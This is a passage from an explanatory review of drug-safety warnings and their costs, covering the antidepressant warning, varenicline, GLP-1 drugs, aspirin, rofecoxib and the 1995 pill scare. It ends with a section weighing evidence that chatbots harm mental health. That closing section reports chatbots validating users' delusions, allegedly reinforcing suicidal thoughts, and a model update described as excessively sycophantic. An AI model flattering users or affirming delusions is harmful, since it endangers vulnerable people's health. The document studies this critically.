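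British data support the same conclusion. Spielmans and colleagues report that Wheeler and colleagues found no change in the trend of hospital admissions for self-harm among 12- to 17-year-olds after 2003, although prescribing had fallen further than in the United States. The evidence that suicide attempts increased therefore comes largely from one proxy measure, and sources that record self-harm more directly mostly do not confirm the increase.

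### Did more young people die?

The claim that the warning led to deaths seems to have started with Robert Gibbons and colleagues (2007), in *Early Evidence on the Effects of Regulators' Suicidality Warnings*. They reported that the US youth suicide rate rose 14% between 2003 and 2004, the largest one-year change since current records began in 1979. In the Netherlands, youth suicides rose about half between 2003 and 2005 while prescriptions fell 22%.

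The American timing doesn't fit well. The boxed warning came in October 2004, so it can't explain an increase over the whole of that year. The FDA's advisories had begun in 2003, which leaves room for an earlier effect. But Whitely and colleagues say that SSRI use did not fall significantly until 2005, a year when youth suicides went down. (Spielmans and colleagues describe the 2005 rate as basically unchanged.)

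The Dutch rise was from 34 deaths to 51. Chance alone would produce a gap that large between counts this small about one time in 15, and more often if a researcher picked the years after seeing the data.

Gibbons and colleagues also predicted 44 more suicides among American children under 15 in 2005 than in 2003, but there was no substantial increase. Gibbons acknowledged that the forecast was wrong, but said the real question was whether the most severely ill children were still getting treatment. Kafali's survey suggests that they were.

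In 2014, Lu and colleagues reported no change in suicides in any age group, a result their critics emphasize. The study was too small to detect a modest effect on deaths. At the rates it reports, roughly three to nine adolescents in the health plans died by suicide each quarter. A 20% increase would have added about one death a quarter, too few to distinguish from the usual variation.

Some of the same researchers reported in 2020 that suicide deaths among adolescents and young adults had increased after the warnings. The 2024 review identified 34 studies and kept the 11 that met its standards for research design. It also describes "marked increases" in poisonings and suicide deaths after care declined, and it recommends that the FDA replace the boxed warning with a routine one.

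The review's standards for choosing studies are reasonable. In their 2021 reply, Soumerai and his co-authors rank an interrupted time series with a comparison group just below a randomised trial. They put studies with no data from before the event at the bottom, because those studies can't show a change. But the reviewers had done this kind of time series study themselves, and the 11 studies in the review include the 2014 one that Soumerai, Zhang and Lu worked on. Choosing studies by their design also doesn't fix a poor measure of suicide attempts. *a call for evidence based fear free practice* (2025), published by Mad in America, a website critical of psychiatry, objects that critics had already "debunked" important studies in the review, including the 2014 study. "Debunked" is too strong, since Lu and colleagues had answered several of the objections, but the review's conclusion about attempts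 still depends on how well poisonings measure them.

Khan and colleagues go much further than the review. They attribute the deaths of 2,365 children and 3,593 young adults to the warning, without explaining where those numbers come from, and want the FDA to remove the boxed warning from all antidepressants. Their main evidence is that the suicide rate among 10- to 14-year-olds has tripled since 2001–2005, while the rate among people over 55 has risen much less.

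Most of that increase came too late to be explained by the drop in antidepressant use. Barber and her co-authors found that the youth suicide rate was largely flat from 2000 to 2010 and rose in 2011. By then, according to Kafali's figures, antidepressant use had been back at its old level for about two years. People over 55 are also a poor comparison group because their lives differ from those of 12-year-olds in so many other ways.

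Evidence from other countries is mixed, and much of it involves small numbers. In Sweden, youth suicides rose from 43 in 2003 to 59 in 2007, which Isacsson and Ahlner blamed on the warnings. But suicides had jumped from 30 to 47 in a single year before any warning. In the Canadian province of Manitoba, Katz and colleagues found a significant rise in youth suicides after regulators issued a warning there, but no rise in attempts. Aboriginal youth accounted for at least 74% of the suicides between 2003 and 2005. In an earlier period, only about 7% of Aboriginal youth who died by suicide had received psychiatric care. Spielmans and colleagues infer that few of them would have taken antidepressants even without a warning.

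Britain is the most informative case because prescribing fell so sharply there. Wheeler's study found that the youth suicide rate had been declining since 1993 and that the trend did not change after 2003. The data on deaths stop in 2005, so they can't rule out a delayed effect, but they make a large, immediate effect unlikely.

### Australia and the opposite correlation

Defenders of the warning also cite correlations. Australia's regulator changed its antidepressant leaflets in 2005 but did not require a boxed warning. Whitely and colleagues found that antidepressant dispensing to Australians aged 27 and under rose by about 66% per person between 2008 and 2018, while the suicide rate among those under 25 rose by 49%. In the country's two most populous states, intentional poisonings among 5- to 19-year-olds rose by 98% between 2006 and 2016. The drugs most often involved in these poisonings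 overlapped substantially with those doctors most often prescribed to young people.

These figures count against the simple idea that more prescribing means fewer suicides, but they don't show that antidepressants caused the increase in suicides. If more young Australians were becoming depressed, both prescriptions and suicides would have gone up. Whitely and colleagues concede that they can't isolate any one cause. The government also changed how it counted prescriptions partway through the period.

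An earlier Australian study by Hall and colleagues (2003) linked rising antidepressant use in the 1990s to falling suicide rates. The psychiatrist Ian Hickie, who co-authored the study, later cited it as evidence that treatment prevents suicide. But the link held mainly for older people. Among women aged 15 to 24, antidepressant use increased nearly tenfold while the suicide rate rose by 21%.

Spielmans and colleagues cite a similar pattern in the United States, where adolescents between 2004 and 2016 reported more suicide attempts in years when more of them were taking antidepressants. Soumerai and his co-authors object that this series starts after the first warnings and relies on self-reports. Spielmans and colleagues agree that such evidence is weak, but argue that anyone who accepts correlations of this kind as evidence against the warning should also accept them as evidence against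 the drugs. That is a fair reply to Gibbons, but less fair as a reply to Lu, who was looking for a sudden change at a particular time.

### What studies of individual patients add

A correlation across a population may not hold for the individuals in it, and assuming that it does is known as the ecological fallacy. Studies that follow individual patients avoid this problem. In *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, Dawson and Pies (2026) summarise 13 such studies, published between 2005 and 2024. They conclude that antidepressants protect adults overall and do not increase completed suicide in younger people. One of the 13 is the FDA's analysis, which found more suicidal thoughts and behaviour among young people on the drugs.

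Other studies of individuals are less reassuring. Spielmans and colleagues describe one that compared young people who had attempted or died by suicide after hospital treatment for severe depression with similar patients who had not. The odds of an attempt were about 1.5 times as high among those on antidepressants. The odds of dying by suicide were about 16 times as high, but this figure is based on only eight deaths, and its confidence interval begins at 1.65 and has no upper limit. Doctors also tend to prescribe antidepressants to sicker patients, who are at greater risk anyway. The researchers matched patients on several risk factors to allow for this, but they may not have fully succeeded.

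Even perfect evidence about the drugs would not settle whether the warning did more harm than good. Lu and her co-authors pointed out in their 2014 reply that antidepressants could make some young people suicidal and a warning might still fail to reduce that risk. The warning could do more harm than good if it kept the drugs from a larger number of people they would have helped. But even if the drugs prevent suicide on balance, the warning could do good if doctors kept prescribing them and caught the patients who reacted badly.

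There is little evidence that doctors monitored their patients more closely after the warning. The 2024 review found only one study that measured monitoring for suicidal thoughts and behaviour, and that study showed no increase. Parents may have watched their children more carefully at home, but medical records would probably miss this. Still, the evidence that the warning's central instruction worked is no better than the evidence that the warning caused deaths.

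### Britain makes its warning more prominent

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) took the opposite approach to the American critics on 15 October 2026, when it announced a boxed warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour in the leaflets that come with all antidepressants, along with a card for patients to carry. In 2027, doctors will also receive a leaflet on benefits and risks to give to patients. The agency's chief safety officer, Alison Cave, said in the MHRA's announcement (2026) that the aim was to make the existing warnings clearer and easier to notice, "not to discourage use".

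The decision was mainly about communication. MHRA's *Antidepressants* (2026), a notice to clinicians, says patients and families had complained that the leaflets did not convey the risks adequately. An expert group met between May 2024 and July 2025, heard directly from some of these patients and families, and considered their views alongside research published since 2019. The notice tells patients that the risks are not new. The decision is therefore not a ruling that the American warning did no harm.

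The British wording also differs from the American box of 2004. It is written for patients instead of prescribers, and it includes a request to tell someone they trust that they are taking the medicine, a list of changes to look out for, and a warning not to stop suddenly. The card begins with a statement that the medicine is an effective treatment. A focus group of patients helped to finalise the text. These choices might make the warning less likely to scare people away, though nobody yet knows whether they will.

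One sentence in the box could cause unnecessary alarm. It says that the risk is highest in adults under 25 but "applies to people of all ages". The agency's own guidance page, also headed *Antidepressants*, says there is no evidence that SSRIs and related drugs increase the risk of suicide in the general adult population. Both statements can be true, because the box is about suicidal thoughts and behaviour and the guidance is about suicide, but a 50-year-old reading the leaflet is unlikely to notice the difference.

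### What evidence could settle the dispute?

The fall in treatment is well established, although its estimated size depends on how far researchers extend the earlier trend. Fear probably contributed to the fall, but researchers have mostly inferred this from timing. The evidence for a rise in suicide attempts is weak, and the evidence for as many deaths as Khan and colleagues claim is weaker. A small increase in deaths remains possible, because most of the studies could not have detected one.

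More national trend data are unlikely to settle this question. Researchers would learn more from records that follow the same young people through diagnosis, treatment, self-harm and death, and that consistently measure how ill they were and whether injuries were deliberate. They could then identify patients who were not prescribed an antidepressant after the warning but probably would have been before it. The critics' argument would be much stronger if those patients did worse than similar patients treated earlier, and would largely fail if they mostly had mild symptoms and did no worse.

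Britain could now collect some of this evidence. The MHRA plans to use the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, a database of patient records, to study the effect of the new card and leaflets. The study would be more convincing if the agency published its methods beforehand and measured new prescriptions and follow-up appointments as well as self-harm. Although Soumerai and his co-authors are right that a regulator can't send a national warning to a random sample of the population, the agency could send the 2027 leaflet to a random selection of medical practices a few months before the rest and compare the two groups' patients.

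## What happened with other drugs when regulators acted early or late?

The antidepressant dispute concerns a single warning, which can't show whether regulators usually act too early or too late. Researchers have counted how often the FDA acts on signals and reviewed how its warnings affected patient care. For a few other drugs, later evidence showed fairly clearly whether the harm was real.

### How often do signals hold up?

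The FDA often changes drug labels. *A Framework for Evaluating the Impact of Prescription Drug Postmarketing Safety Labeling Changes* (Duke-Margolis Center for Health Policy, 2019) cites an analysis of 278 new drugs, 70% of which received at least one safety update after approval. Stronger action is less common. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) followed 560 new drugs for a median of 12 years. For 130 of them (23%), the FDA withdrew the drug over safety concerns, added a boxed warning or issued a public safety communication.

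*Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (Dhodapkar et al., 2022) examines the 603 potential signals that the FDA published from its adverse event database between 2008 and 2019. By the end of 2021, the FDA had resolved 413 of them. It took action on 322 of those (78%) and closed the other 91 without action. Nearly all the actions included a label change, and 59 included a public communication.

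The 78% is not the share of signals that proved true. FDA staff had screened these signals before publishing them, and the researchers concluded that the agency has "a low evidentiary threshold" for adding adverse events to labels, HCPLive reported.

The researchers then looked for published studies on the 82 signals from 2014 and 2015, of which the FDA had resolved 76. They found relevant studies for 57, and for 17 of those (30%) at least one study supported the FDA's decision. A study could support a decision to act by finding a significant link between the drug and the event, or a decision not to act by finding no significant link. The FDA's Sentinel system analyses insurance claims and other health data from millions of patients. It had published relevant assessments for only four of the signals, and none of them supported the FDA's decision.

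### Why an uncorroborated signal may still be true

The other 70% are not all false alarms. There was no relevant research on 19 of the 76 resolved signals. Where there was research, it often couldn't confirm or rule out a signal, because 70% of the 1,712 publications were case reports or case series, which have no comparison group. Dhodapkar and colleagues also suggest that the FDA may have relied on evidence it never made public.

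Rare harms are hard to confirm even with a good study. Suppose a drug doubles the yearly risk of an injury from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Researchers would need to follow about 235,000 people on the drug and as many off it for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and for many drugs nobody will ever run a study that large.

Case reports also reveal drug reactions that better studies miss. Aagaard and Hansen (2009) reviewed drug safety research and found that only case reports and spontaneous reports had revealed previously unknown reactions. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* describes a famous example, in which a doctor reported that three newborns had turned grey and died after injections of the antibiotic chloramphenicol. He published in the hope that others would provide better evidence, and another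 team confirmed the danger within the year.

However, a rise in reports after a warning does little to confirm the harm, since publicity alone can increase reporting. *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles* gives the example of France, where reports of a type of muscle breakdown more than doubled after a warning about it in 2001.

The true proportion of false alarms is therefore unknown. *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials* points out that there is no generally accepted standard for deciding whether a signal was real. It also cites a review finding that about two thirds of the FDA's major safety actions in 2009 relied on spontaneous case reports. A regulator that ignored such reports would raise fewer false alarms, but it would make many of its most important decisions late or not at all.

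### What did the warnings do to care?

Whether a signal is true matters less if the warning doesn't change what doctors do. Dusetzina, Higashi and colleagues (2012) reviewed 49 studies of FDA warnings about 16 drugs or drug classes. According to *Many Federal drug risk alerts fail to achieve the recommended changes*, a US government summary of the review, the results depended on what the warning asked for:

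- Advice to monitor patients more closely had little effect, or only a temporary one.
- Warnings against prescribing two drugs together did change practice, but often only after months or years.
- Warnings against using a drug in a particular group often led to large decreases in that group, and smaller ones among patients who were not at risk.

The antidepressant warning fits this pattern. Treatment fell, including among adults the warning didn't cover, and there was little sign of closer monitoring. But this isn't independent support, because three drugs or drug classes, including antidepressants, made up nearly half of the studies.

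Warnings seem to work better when they spell out what prescribers should do. *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* compared two warnings about giving antipsychotics to people with dementia in Scotland. It found much stronger evidence of an effect for the 2004 warning than for the 2009 one, and linked the difference to how regulators designed and distributed the warnings.

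Publicity can also affect how doctors respond to a warning. In January 2013 the FDA warned that the sleeping pill zolpidem (Ambien) could leave people dangerously drowsy the next day. The news media covered this widely, and doctors moved patients from high doses to low ones. In May the agency formally changed the label and added a warning about driving after taking the extended-release version, but the media covered this much less. The Duke-Margolis Center for Health Policy reports no further change in prescribing. Publicity was useful here because the message was easy to act on and patients could keep taking the drug.

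A group of researchers who oppose the FDA's antidepressant warning published a review of earlier FDA warnings in 2013. In an article on HowStuffWorks, they write that about a third of those warnings "backfired", leaving patients without care they needed or causing other harm.

The review doesn't support that wording. It covered 18 studies, and a third of those that met its minimum standards, about six, detected unintended consequences. That is different from a third of all warnings, and an unintended consequence may be fairly harmless, such as a switch to a similar drug. Only two of the 18 studies (11%) examined patients' health, so the review couldn't have shown that a third of warnings left patients worse off. Half the studies found that the FDA's action had a modest effect or none. A 2012 white paper from the same project was more cautious than the later article. *Paper Looks to Establish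 Best Practices for Evaluating Effectiveness of Regulations* (Gaffney, 2012) reports the white paper's conclusion that gaps in the evidence made any assessment of the FDA's policies premature.

A larger review, *Measuring the impact of medicines regulatory interventions* (Goedecke, Morales and colleagues, 2018), gives a more favourable count. It found 153 studies from around the world, 42 of which measured health outcomes. Of those 42, 27 (64%) reported a benefit, 12 found little or no effect, and three were inconclusive. This count has the opposite weakness. Few of the studies looked for unintended effects, so a warning could count as a success because the targeted injury became less common, even if patients who stopped taking the drug did worse. All four researchers were affiliated with the EMA, which issues such warnings itself.

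The findings of both reviews depend on which warnings researchers chose to study and how they studied them. Most studies of label changes look at boxed warnings, which make up only about 9% of those changes. Studies with weaker designs may also exaggerate the effects of warnings. *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England* notes that more rigorous studies tend to report smaller or more mixed results.

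### Varenicline and suicidal thoughts

Varenicline, sold in the United States as Chantix, helps people stop smoking. The FDA approved it in May 2006 after trials with 4,690 patients, most of whom took part for only 12 weeks. The trials showed no sign of serious psychiatric harm, but after the drug went on sale, the FDA received reports of suicidal thoughts and of aggressive and erratic behaviour. It issued a first safety communication in November 2007, a public health advisory in February 2008 and a boxed warning in July 2009.

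These reports were hard to interpret because smokers are more likely than non-smokers to die by suicide, and people who give up nicotine often become irritable or low in mood. A smoker who became depressed while taking varenicline might also have become depressed using another method to quit, or without trying to quit.

The FDA required the manufacturer to run a large trial. In that trial, EAGLES (Anthenelli et al., 2016), researchers randomly assigned about 8,000 smokers to varenicline, the antidepressant bupropion, nicotine patches or a placebo. Roughly half had a history of psychiatric illness. Among those without such a history, 1.3% on varenicline had a significant psychiatric event, compared with 2.4% on placebo. Among those with a history, 6.5% on varenicline had one, compared with 4.9% on placebo, a difference that chance could explain. The trial doesn't rule out a small risk for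 people with psychiatric illness, but it makes the large risk people had feared very unlikely. The FDA removed the boxed warning in December 2016, nine years after its first communication.

By then many smokers had missed out on varenicline. Desai, Good and colleagues (2019), in *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use*, used an interrupted time series to follow prescriptions in the health system for US veterans. In the year after the February 2008 advisory, the number of veterans taking varenicline each quarter fell by 69%, from 32,581 to 10,182. In Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, prescriptions fell by 38%. Most of the fall among veterans came before the boxed warning and so resulted from the milder steps taken earlier.

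The FDA's warning was only one cause of the larger fall among veterans. Newspaper reports had led to a congressional hearing at which varenicline was called a "suicide-inducing drug", and the veterans' health system had added its own warnings and required an assessment of suicide risk. The Medicaid figure is probably a better guide to the effect of an FDA warning alone, although it also reflects press coverage.

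The harm depends on what smokers did instead of taking varenicline. The number of veterans using nicotine replacement rose by about 17,900 per quarter in the same year, equal to 80% of the fall in varenicline users. Many may therefore have switched to a less effective treatment rather than going without. But the Duke-Margolis Center for Health Policy cites research suggesting that use of nicotine replacement did not change nationally while varenicline use declined.

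Desai and colleagues estimate that the fall in varenicline use may have led to 454 deaths among veterans. They assumed that without the warnings, use would have stayed at its 2008 level until 2016, and 411,712 more patients would have taken the drug. They then assumed that about 5% of them would have quit smoking, and used another study to estimate how many lives this would have saved.

They acknowledge that readers may find the result speculative, and they cite a British study that followed patients for two years and found no difference in deaths between varenicline and nicotine replacement, though two years is too short to see most of the benefit of quitting. The number of missing patients looks like a sum of quarterly counts, which would make the estimate too high because a patient who took the drug in two quarters is counted twice. The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves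 out smokers outside the veterans' system and varenicline use was still growing quickly when the warnings came. The death toll is very uncertain, but it is hard to believe that the warnings did no harm.

Varenicline prescribing recovered slowly after the evidence changed. At the end of 2018, two years after the FDA removed the boxed warning, the number of veterans taking the drug was still 42% below its peak.

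### GLP-1 drugs and suicidal thoughts

GLP-1 receptor agonists imitate a gut hormone and treat diabetes and obesity. They include liraglutide and semaglutide, which is sold as Ozempic and Wegovy. In July 2023 Iceland's medicines agency told the EMA that several people had experienced suicidal thoughts or harmed themselves while taking one of these two drugs. The EMA began a review, saying it was not yet clear whether the medicines or the patients' underlying conditions were responsible (Hospital Pharmacy Europe, *No evidence of causal link between GLP-1 receptor agonists and suicide*). By April 2024 the British regulator had received 28 reports for semaglutide and 23 for liraglutide, a small number for drugs so widely used (The Pharmaceutical Journal, *EMA finds no link between GLP-1 receptor agonists and suicidal thoughts*, 2024).

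In December 2023, the EMA's safety committee could not conclude whether GLP-1 drugs cause suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and it asked the companies for more information (Manalac, *EMA Finds No Link Between GLP-1 Drugs and Suicidal Thoughts, Self-Harm*). In April 2024, nine months after the review began, the committee decided that the evidence did not support a causal link (EMA, *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) 8-11 April 2024*, 2024).

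The FDA took longer but did more. It had started its own investigation in July 2023, and CBS News reported that the issue appeared in the agency's quarterly list of signals on 2 January 2024. Nine days later the FDA told the public it had found no evidence of a link but couldn't rule out a small risk, because there were so few cases in the trials. This was a sensible way to handle a weak signal, since patients learned of the investigation without being told the drugs were dangerous.

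The FDA pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients and found no increase in suicidality, depression or psychosis. It also used Sentinel to compare self-harm among about 1.2 million people who started a GLP-1 drug for diabetes and 1.1 million who started another type of diabetes drug, and again found no increase. The FDA (2026) announced the results in January, two and a half years after it began to investigate. The evidence is strong for typical patients but weaker for people with serious mental illness, because several of the main weight-loss trials excluded them.

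At the same time, the FDA asked the manufacturers of three weight-loss products to remove a warning about suicidality from their labels. The warning had been there since the FDA approved the products, because of reports of suicidality with various older weight-loss medicines, not because of the 2023 reports. The labels of GLP-1 drugs for diabetes had no such warning, even when the active ingredient was the same.

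Nobody seems to have measured how much harm the warning did. HMP Global Learning Network (2026) suggests that the warning may have made patients anxious, put some off treatment, or led others to blame the drug for psychiatric symptoms they already had. The warning seems unlikely to have greatly reduced treatment, because manufacturers couldn't keep up with demand for much of this period.

The FDA cleared the GLP-1 drugs much faster than varenicline mainly because most of the data it needed already existed. Companies had run dozens of placebo-controlled trials that the agency could combine, and Sentinel could supply a comparison group of a million people. For varenicline, researchers had to recruit thousands of smokers for a new trial.

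### Aspirin and Reye's syndrome

Regulators have also waited too long. Reye's syndrome is a rare illness in which a child recovering from a viral infection, usually flu or chickenpox, develops brain swelling and liver damage. About three in ten American children with reported cases died.

*Reye's Syndrome and Salicylate Use* (Starko and colleagues, 1980) compared seven children in Arizona who had the syndrome with 16 classmates who had been ill at the same time but had not developed it. All seven had taken aspirin or a related drug, compared with eight of the classmates. This was a weak signal, but larger studies in Ohio and Michigan soon found a similar link. In February 1982 the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the US public health agency, advised avoiding aspirin where possible for children with chickenpox or suspected flu. In June the health secretary, Richard Schweiker, announced plans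 for a warning on the label.

Aspirin manufacturers objected that the studies were flawed. One reasonable objection was that parents of a gravely ill child may remember the medicines they gave better than other parents do. Schweiker dropped the plan in November 1982 and called for more research.

The government's new study, *Public Health Service Study on Reye's Syndrome and Medications* (Hurwitz et al., 1985), used several comparison groups to try to deal with this problem. It reported that 93% of the children with the syndrome (28 of 30) had taken aspirin or a related drug, compared with 46% of the 145 children in the comparison groups. Manufacturers began adding warnings voluntarily in 1985, and the FDA made them compulsory in 1986.

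The CDC recorded 555 cases of Reye's syndrome in 1980, around 200 a year in 1983 and 1984, and about 100 a year in 1985 and 1986. *Reye's Syndrome in the United States from 1981 through 1997* (Belay et al., 1999) reports no more than 36 in any year from 1987 onwards. If a warning label on aspirin in late 1982 had immediately cut cases to 36 a year, nearly 400 fewer children would have fallen ill between 1983 and 1985, and about 120 fewer would have died.

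That is a rough estimate. Cases had already fallen by more than half before 1983, as news of the link reached parents and doctors, so a label might not have prevented the remaining cases straight away. Some of the children probably had inherited metabolic disorders that doctors could not yet identify. But doctors did not report some cases, which would make the true toll higher.

The government had a case for acting in 1982 even without certainty about the cause, because parents could treat a fever with acetaminophen (paracetamol) instead. If the warning had been a false alarm, few children would have suffered. The government could have required the label while a better study was under way, even though waiting for the results made sense scientifically.

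### Rofecoxib and heart attacks

The painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) went on sale in 1999 as a treatment for arthritis that was easier on the stomach than older drugs. Its manufacturer, Merck, had compared it with one of those drugs, naproxen, in a trial of 8,076 patients called VIGOR. The results, which Merck announced in March 2000, confirmed that rofecoxib caused about half as many serious stomach problems. But 20 patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen. (The original journal article left out three of the 20.)

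Merck argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts, as low-dose aspirin does. VIGOR had no placebo group, so its results could not show whether rofecoxib was harmful or naproxen was protective. But to explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does.

A trial designed to measure heart attacks could have settled whether rofecoxib raised the risk of them, but nobody completed one. In April 2002 the FDA added the VIGOR results to the label and advised caution in patients with heart disease. The answer finally came from APPROVe, a trial that tested whether rofecoxib could prevent bowel polyps. Bresalier and colleagues (2005) reported that 46 of 1,287 patients on the drug had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of 1,299 on placebo. Merck withdrew rofecoxib on 30 September 2004.

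*Risk of Cardiovascular Events and Rofecoxib* (Jüni et al., 2004) argued that this should have happened years earlier. It pooled the trials in the order their results became available and found that by the end of 2000, patients on rofecoxib had about 2.3 times as many heart attacks as patients in the comparison groups (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.3). VIGOR, the trial that had raised the concern, accounted for a large share of these heart attacks, so the analysis was not fully independent of it. Still, the evidence in 2000 was good enough to justify a prominent warning and an urgent new trial.

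In the best-known estimate of the harm, FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues (2005) calculated that rofecoxib had probably caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. A few months earlier, in an internal FDA memo, Graham had put the number of extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths at about 28,000. The estimates differ mainly because the memo used the modest increase in risk he had seen in patients' medical records, while the later estimate used the larger increases from Merck's trials.

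Both numbers include people who took the drug before anyone had seen the VIGOR results, so neither measures the harm from the delay alone. Without rofecoxib, many patients would have taken another painkiller, and some of those carry similar risks. A large 2013 analysis of trials found that diclofenac, a common alternative, raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes about as much as drugs of rofecoxib's type. Switching would also have caused more stomach bleeding in some patients. Even so, the delay probably injured thousands of people, because the drug was extremely popular and heart attacks are common. Individual doctors were unlikely to notice the harm, because a heart attack in an older patient with arthritis is rarely surprising.

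### The 1995 pill scare

A regulator can also do damage when it is right about a risk. On 18 October 1995, Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned doctors that newer types of contraceptive pill carried about twice the risk of blood clots in the veins as older types. About 1.5 million British women were taking the newer pills. The warning was based on three studies that had not yet been published.

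The risk was small for any one woman. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (Gigerenzer et al., 2007) puts it at about one clot a year for every 7,000 women on the older pills and two for every 7,000 on the newer ones. Pregnancy is riskier than either, at about four per 7,000. But the media reported that the risk had doubled, and many women stopped taking the pill altogether, although the committee had advised them to finish their current packet.

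Furedi (1999), in *The Public Health Implications of the 1995 "Pill Scare"*, reported about 13,600 more abortions in England and Wales in 1996 than in 1995, an increase of 9%. Births rose too. The timing fits the scare well, because abortions had been falling for several years. However, abortions kept rising until at least 1998, long after the immediate panic, so other causes may have contributed.

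There was no visible benefit to offset this. Farmer and colleagues (2000) found that the newer pills' share of use fell from 53% to 14%, but the rate of clots among women on the pill hardly changed (ratio of later to earlier rate 1.04, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 1.39). If the newer pills doubled the risk, the rate should have fallen by about a quarter, for a ratio of about 0.75, just outside that interval. A risk increase of about 50% would fit the data better.

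Later research has mostly confirmed the committee's warning that the newer pills carry a higher risk, though often somewhat less than double that of older pills. Its mistake was to publicise a relative risk without making sure women understood how rare clots were, or that an unplanned pregnancy was more likely to cause one than the pill was. Switching to an older pill slightly reduced a woman's risk, but she was at greater risk than before if she stopped taking the pill and became pregnant.

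### The five cases compared

These cases are well known because something went wrong, so they can't show whether false alarms or delays are more common. The estimates of harm also vary widely in quality. For example, the number of abortions is a count, while the number of deaths linked to varenicline is based on a series of assumptions.

| Drug and suspected harm | First signal | Action | Resolution | Cost of the error |
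|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varenicline: suicidal thoughts and behaviour | Reports to the FDA by 2007 | Public communications in 2007 and 2008, boxed warning in 2009 | EAGLES found no significant increase; FDA removed the box in 2016 | Prescriptions fell 38% in Medicaid within a year; Desai and colleagues' estimate of 454 deaths among veterans is speculative |
| GLP-1 drugs: suicidal thoughts and behaviour | Earlier reports about older weight-loss drugs; reports about GLP-1 drugs in 2023 | Warning on weight-loss labels from approval; reviews from July 2023 | EMA found no support for a causal link in 2024; FDA asked for the warning's removal in 2026 | Unmeasured; possibly anxiety and some missed treatment |
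| Aspirin: Reye's syndrome | Arizona study in 1980 | Official advice in 1982, compulsory label in 1986 | Government study confirmed the link in 1985 | Perhaps 120 deaths from 1983 to 1985, if a label would have worked at once |
| Rofecoxib: heart attacks | VIGOR in 2000 | Label change in 2002, withdrawal in 2004 | APPROVe confirmed the risk in 2004 | About 28,000 to 140,000 serious heart problems while on sale, only some of them due to the delay |
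| Newer contraceptive pills: blood clots | Three unpublished studies in 1995 | Warning to doctors in October 1995 | Later studies mostly confirmed a small increase in risk | About 13,600 more abortions in 1996 than in 1995, not all necessarily due to the scare |

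## How strong is the evidence that chatbots harm mental health?

In each of the five drug cases, researchers eventually compared people who took the drug with people who took something else or nothing. Researchers have only begun to make similar comparisons for chatbots. Most of the research describes people who became ill while using a chatbot, or tests what a chatbot writes to an imaginary patient. Neither kind of research can show that a chatbot made someone ill who would otherwise have stayed well.

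### Single cases

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her chat logs show that the chatbot encouraged this belief. She recovered in hospital on antipsychotic medication but became ill again three months later while still using chatbots heavily.

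If a symptom returns when a patient restarts a drug, that can be strong evidence that the drug causes it. This relapse is harder to interpret because the woman had also stopped her antipsychotic and gone back to a prescribed stimulant, and either change could bring on psychosis without a chatbot. She had also been short of sleep before the first episode.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes another case. The doctors thought the chatbot was one of several factors that affected the patient's behaviour and willingness to accept treatment, but they did not consider it the main cause.

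Even when a chat log proves that a chatbot encouraged a delusion, we can't tell from it how the patient would have fared without the chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, likewise concludes that such cases can suggest how chatbots might cause or worsen psychosis but can't establish that they do.

News stories, including those behind the 36 cases that Hudon reviewed, have the same problem and usually less medical detail. Several lawsuits allege that chatbots reinforced the suicidal thoughts of users who later died. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, treat these as unproven allegations that don't show whether chatbots caused harm or how often such harm occurs. They also note that the repeated reports have drawn attention from clinicians and regulators.

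### The 185 reports

The nearest equivalent to the FDA's database of adverse event reports is a collection held by the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe chatbots harmed them or someone close to them. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed the reports the group received through its website between August 2025 and February 2026. After removing duplicates and reports with too little detail, they had 95 reports from users and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others.

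Clinicians found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 of the 185 reports (55%). Fifty of those 102 (49%) also described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs. Grandiose delusions were more common than persecutory ones, and almost half of the 102 people believed the AI was conscious. Eleven reports mentioned suicidal thoughts, and four described a death by suicide.

Two clinicians read each report, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two gave the same rating for delusions 71% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.52, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was also 0.52 for whether the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. The 49% figure therefore combines two judgements on which trained readers often disagreed. Kappa was lower still, at 0.35, for whether the person was becoming mentally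 ill for the first time, the judgement that matters most for deciding whether chatbots can trigger an illness.

The form's questions may have shaped some of the answers. The form had a question for relatives and friends about whether the person had said that the AI was "conscious, alive, or a real person", which may help explain why many reports mentioned this belief. It had no question for them about earlier psychiatric diagnoses, and only 9% of their reports mentioned one, compared with 55% of the reports from users. Some people whose illness looked new to a relative may have had a psychiatric history that the report left out.

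Most of the 86 reports that gave a date placed the start of the harm between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made its GPT-4o model excessively sycophantic, and ChatGPT began drawing on users' earlier conversations. Both changes might have contributed to the harm. But the form opened in August 2025, and people are more likely to report something recent. The number of users was also growing.

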